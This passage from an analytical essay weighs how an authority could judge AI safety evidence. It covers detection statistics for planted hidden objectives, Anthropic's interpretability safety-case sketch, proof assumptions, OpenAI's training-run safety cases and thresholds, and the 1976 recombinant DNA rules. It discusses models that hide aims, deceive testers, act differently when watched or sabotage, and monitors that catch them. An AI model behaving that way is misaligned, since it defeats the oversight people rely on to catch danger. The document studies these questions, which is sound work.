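If the method detected 99 per cent of harmful models, it would miss only one of the 100, and the probability that a cleared model is harmful would fall to about 0.12 per cent. An alarm would not be conclusive, because at a 90 per cent detection rate 45 of the 135 flagged models would be harmless, and a strict authority would hold those too.

The result depends heavily on how dangerous people thought the model was beforehand:

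| Detection rate | Chance of danger after a clean result, if it was 1% before | If it was 10% | If it was 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.9% | 9% | 47% |
| 90% | 0.11% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.011% | 0.12% | 1.0% |
| 99.99% | 0.00011% | 0.0012% | 0.011% |

The top row is close to the best rate that AI agents reached when they read descriptions of activations in a model with one planted objective. At that rate, a clean result hardly changes anyone's estimate. The table also shows why two honest experts could accept the same measurements and still disagree about release. If one expert's estimate before the test is 1 per cent and the other's is 50, a clean result from a method with 90 per cent detection lowers them to 0.11 and 9.5 per cent. Testing the method cannot show which starting estimate was right.

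### How many planted faults it takes

An authority would also need evidence for the detection rate. If the cases are independent, a method with detection rate d has a dⁿ chance of catching all n planted faults. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at least d, researchers need enough cases that dⁿ is no more than 5 per cent. If the method misses one fault, they need considerably more cases.

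| Detection rate to show | Cases needed with no miss | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.99% | About 30,000 | About 47,400 |

If each planted case took a researcher a week, 30,000 cases would take about 600 researcher-years. AI agents could do much of the work, but somebody would have to check that each fault was present and that the agents had not produced thousands of copies of the same few ideas.

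Copies matter because the calculation assumes independent cases. The largest set of planted faults described so far has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. If a method caught all 56 and the cases were independent, the result would support a detection rate of at least 95 per cent. If models that share a behaviour always succeed or fail together, there are only 14 independent cases, and the figure drops to 81 per cent. The models also share a parent network and similar training, so there may be fewer than 14 independent cases.

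The planted faults would also have to be representative of real ones. Suppose that one in ten real hidden aims is of a kind that nobody thinks to plant, and the method misses all of those. A method that detected every planted fault would then detect only 90 per cent of real ones, and a model that had a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous would still have about a 1 per cent chance after a clean result. Testing the method on 30,000 cases would not lower that risk or reveal the problem.

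### A safety case built on interpretability

In 2024 Anthropic worked out how a developer might use interpretability in a safety case. It imagined a model at AI Safety Level 4 that might be able to cause a catastrophe and to deceive the people testing it. The company invented the evidence, with experiments that turned out well, to see whether the argument would hold even then. The argument goes roughly as follows:

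1. Researchers use a method such as sparse autoencoders to find features in every layer, and a weaker, trusted model helps to pick out those related to deception, secret agendas and harmful plans.
2. People examine these features and decide which are so alarming that any activation should end the session. If such features activate more than a handful of times in use, the developer withdraws the model.
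3. The developer never uses the features in training, so training gives the model no reason to hide them.
4. To check for good behaviour that depends on being tested, researchers amplify features related to truth so that the model believes it is in unmonitored use, and then see whether it behaves differently.
5. Researchers try the method on three models with planted faults. The alarming features activate every time these models misbehave, and switching them off stops the misbehaviour.
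6. One team builds models with hidden faults, and another team, which does not know what the faults are, catches all of them.

The fifth step uses only three models. Even if the method caught all three, and the cases were independent, this would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the detection rate is above 37 per cent. The safety case therefore relies mainly on the game between the two teams. Anthropic recognised that it was not obvious what score should count as success. The searching team might lose a round, improve its method and win every round after that. A strict statistician would then restart the count, because the earlier wins came from a different method, and would want 299 new cases to show 99 per cent detection. Anthropic expected faulty models to be hard to make, which would limit their variety, and warned that repeated games could fit the method to the particular models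 used.

The sketch includes a way to estimate whether the autoencoder has missed anything. Researchers would measure how many training examples it takes to plant a reliable secret trigger, and how many examples of a concept the autoencoder needs to learn a feature for it. If a trigger took 200 examples and the autoencoder needed 20, a random tenth of the data would contain 20 on average but often fewer, so the researchers would want to train the autoencoder on a larger share. Anthropic assumed that a deliberate trigger needs fewer examples than a fault that arises naturally, which would make the estimate cautious. It still feared that the numbers might be too large to be practical.

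Anthropic also had doubts about the features themselves. A feature for harmful plans may become active when the model writes about a fictional villain such as Voldemort, and researchers may find no clean way to tell fiction from intent. Amplifying a truth feature may produce such odd activations that the model notices. Interpreting the most subtle features might require a strong model, which could itself be deceptive. Anthropic concluded that none of its sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. It also thought it "probably infeasible" to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world.

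### Measures for proofs

Maturity looks easier to measure for formal verification, because a proof either passes the checker or fails. Proof length is a poor measure. Most of the six million lines that DeepMind's agents produced for Signal connect machine instructions to a model of the processor, and a short proof of an important property could matter more. The strength of the verifier is a better measure, and the guaranteed safe AI framework already grades it in levels. But a perfect verifier can still certify a system against a weak specification, so an authority would also need to consider the assumptions and the specification.

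An authority could ask how many assumptions the proof leaves unproved, and how doubtful each is. If the assumptions fail with probabilities δ₁ to δₖ, the bound that allowed for a faulty world model, p + δ, becomes

P(harm) ≤ p + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₖ.

If ten assumptions each have one chance in 1,000 of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 1 per cent. Unlike the calculation for planted faults, this one does not require independence, because the sum already allows for the worst case. Someone still has to estimate each δ, and for an assumption about how people or ecosystems behave, the estimate might be little more than a guess.

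The value of a proof also depends on how much of the danger its specification covers. Suppose experts put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent, of which 2 points come from attacks on computers and 8 from everything else. A flawless proof that a model cannot break into any protected computer would leave a risk of 8 per cent. The share of the danger covered plays the same role for formal verification as the detection rate does for interpretability, and nobody can measure it without a list of every way a powerful AI could do harm.

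In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of MIRI identify the same gap in tests of what models can do. These tests depend on the assumptions that evaluators have thought of every route to harm, that their practice tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous ones, and that they have drawn out everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might justify these assumptions when the worry is human criminals, whose methods experts can study. They see no clear way to do so for an AI acting on its own, which may notice routes that no person would.

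Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish and defend their assumptions, with outside experts as reviewers, and would halt development if the defence was inadequate. The same rule would suit a formal proof, since its assumptions would already be written down. For now the rule would probably act as a ban, because Barnett and Thiergart believe developers cannot currently justify many of their assumptions.

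### Risk limits in other industries

Regulators of other dangerous technologies set numerical limits. The American nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of one accident with severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Under American and European aviation rules, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

A manufacturer could not demonstrate the aviation figure by flight testing, which would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers instead calculate it from the known failure rates of parts. If two separate systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent, so engineers look for shared causes, such as a mechanic making the same mistake on both systems.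 A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, so an authority would have to rely on tests of the whole system.

Operating records can also correct calculated risk estimates. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have suffered severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, a rate well above the American benchmark, although the reactors differed in design and regulation. Governments could learn this rate because most of the world survived the accidents. Such a record would not help set a limit for a system whose first serious failure might be irrecoverable.

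The consequences also differ in scale. With about 440 reactors in the world, the nuclear benchmark would allow severe core damage about once in 23 years. Many governments tolerate this because the containment building usually limits the harm. If a concealed aim in a superintelligent model were certain to kill everyone, the 0.12 per cent chance of such an aim that remains after a clean result from a test with 99 per cent detection would amount to about ten million expected deaths. Not every concealed aim would be so deadly, and supporters of early release would weigh the deaths from delay against this number. But an authority that considered expected deaths would want far better evidence than any method has yet supplied.

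### OpenAI's safety cases and thresholds

Safety cases have a long history in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on that practice to rethink how AI developers write them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

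The guidelines apply earlier than most proposals, since a developer would need the document to continue training a model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. OpenAI wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and to stop the training run if the rate exceeds a set level. It has not yet published a method for combining such measurements into a probability of harm.

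Two months later OpenAI went further. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grew and human abilities improved. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, a scheme with the same form as Hubinger's rule.

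OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and N is the number of words. If a model gave probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 to two words, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is convenient for setting thresholds because a developer can calculate it for any language model and it changes smoothly as models improve.

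News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in November for developers to agree on common measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements needed before each threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that he accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without approaching a threshold based on perplexity. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

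For the first threshold, OpenAI would look for monitorability as the safeguard. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines this as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model is more monitorable if it writes down its intention to cheat. Researchers can measure monitorability with planted faults, so the sample-size figures above apply to it. A regulator could use interpretability to look for plans that the model never wrote down. OpenAI's choice shows that a company can propose a release condition with the measures it already has, if it accepts evidence from behaviour and written reasoning.

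### Checkers, auditors and consensus

A proof checker is the most impartial test available. Everyone who runs it on the same proof gets the same result, so rival governments could each run their own copy and compare results. But it can only confirm that a program meets its specification. People have to decide whether the specification covers enough harms and whether the assumptions are believable. A ban that relied on a checker would still need a panel to make those two decisions, and lobbying would concentrate on that panel.

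Auditors can judge a wider range of evidence, including interpretability results, but they make mistakes and depend on the developer for access. Adding judges who can each veto a training run makes it less likely that a dangerous run is approved, but more likely that a safe one is blocked. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that under OpenAI's September guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case and any of them could veto the run. If three managers each missed one danger in five, and their errors were independent, they would let a dangerous run through only 0.8 per cent of the time. But if each also wrongly vetoed one safe run in ten, together they would block 27 per cent of safe runs. Their errors would not be fully independent, since all three would read the same document.

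The managers responsible for a training run also work for the company that wants it to go ahead. OpenAI would count safety cases and responses to incidents in these managers' performance reviews, which would give them a personal reason to take care. Decisions may also go to an internal advisory group, with oversight from a board committee. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". This was a small-scale release condition, and it shows that a company can restrain itself even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI set the condition and judged whether it had met it, and outsiders had no say in how much evidence was enough.

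Companies can also change conditions they set for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic dropped the pledge in a February 2026 rewrite of the policy and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, since a pause by one company may let a less careful one take the lead. But the change shows why a release condition needs a judge who does not lose money by refusing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three companies' policies stated an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards, which falls short of giving an outsider the power to refuse.

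The *Statement on Superintelligence* relies on scientific consensus to judge maturity, as do MIRI's conditions. Such a consensus doesn't come from a single company, and scientists can weigh proofs, scans and track records together. A large group can also be more reliable than its members. If 101 experts judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. In practice, most of them would rely on the same few experiments, many of them run by the companies with access to the largest models, so a poll of experts would measure how persuasive those experiments were. The organisers would also have to decide who counts as an expert, and a group dominated by people who build AI might vote differently from one that included critics of AI.

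An authority could combine these judges. A checker would test the proofs, auditors independent of the developer would plant faults and count how many were missed, and a scientific panel would decide whether the assumptions and the planted faults were realistic. If the authority required approval from all of them, it would face the problem of the three managers and would hold back some safe systems for a long time.

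### The bacteria of 1976

American biologists once worked under rules that depended on a technical safeguard of this kind. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because bacteria carrying the new genes might escape and cause disease. After a conference at Asilomar in California the following year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, issued rules in June 1976. The rules banned some experiments and allowed others only in laboratories with a set level of physical containment and in bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For the riskier permitted experiments, the NIH had to certify the strain, and its makers had to show that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the new DNA under conditions meant to represent the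 natural environment.

The first strain to be certified, χ1776, came from Roy Curtiss's laboratory in Alabama. Curtiss's team had disabled it so that it needed chemicals that are scarce outside a laboratory. It was also awkward to grow, so the rule slowed researchers down.

The requirement that fewer than one cell in 100 million survive worked partly because laboratories could measure it. To show that a strain meets it, a laboratory must test about 300 million cells, which fit in a few millilitres of broth, and find no survivors. Each cell's survival is nearly independent of the others', and bacteria don't behave differently because they are being tested. Researchers who study hidden aims in AI have only dozens of models with deliberately planted aims, and these resemble one another. The models they most need to test are also the ones that might recognise a test and behave differently.

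The NIH was not a neutral judge either, since it funded the research and relied on scientists to advise it. Its rules bound only the work it funded, and private companies followed them voluntarily. From 1978 it relaxed them in stages, mainly because further experiments and several years without an accident had convinced most biologists that the danger was smaller than they had feared. The weakened bacteria had let the work continue while that evidence built up. For advanced AI, by contrast, the evidence in 2026 led Anthropic to raise its own rating of the risk.
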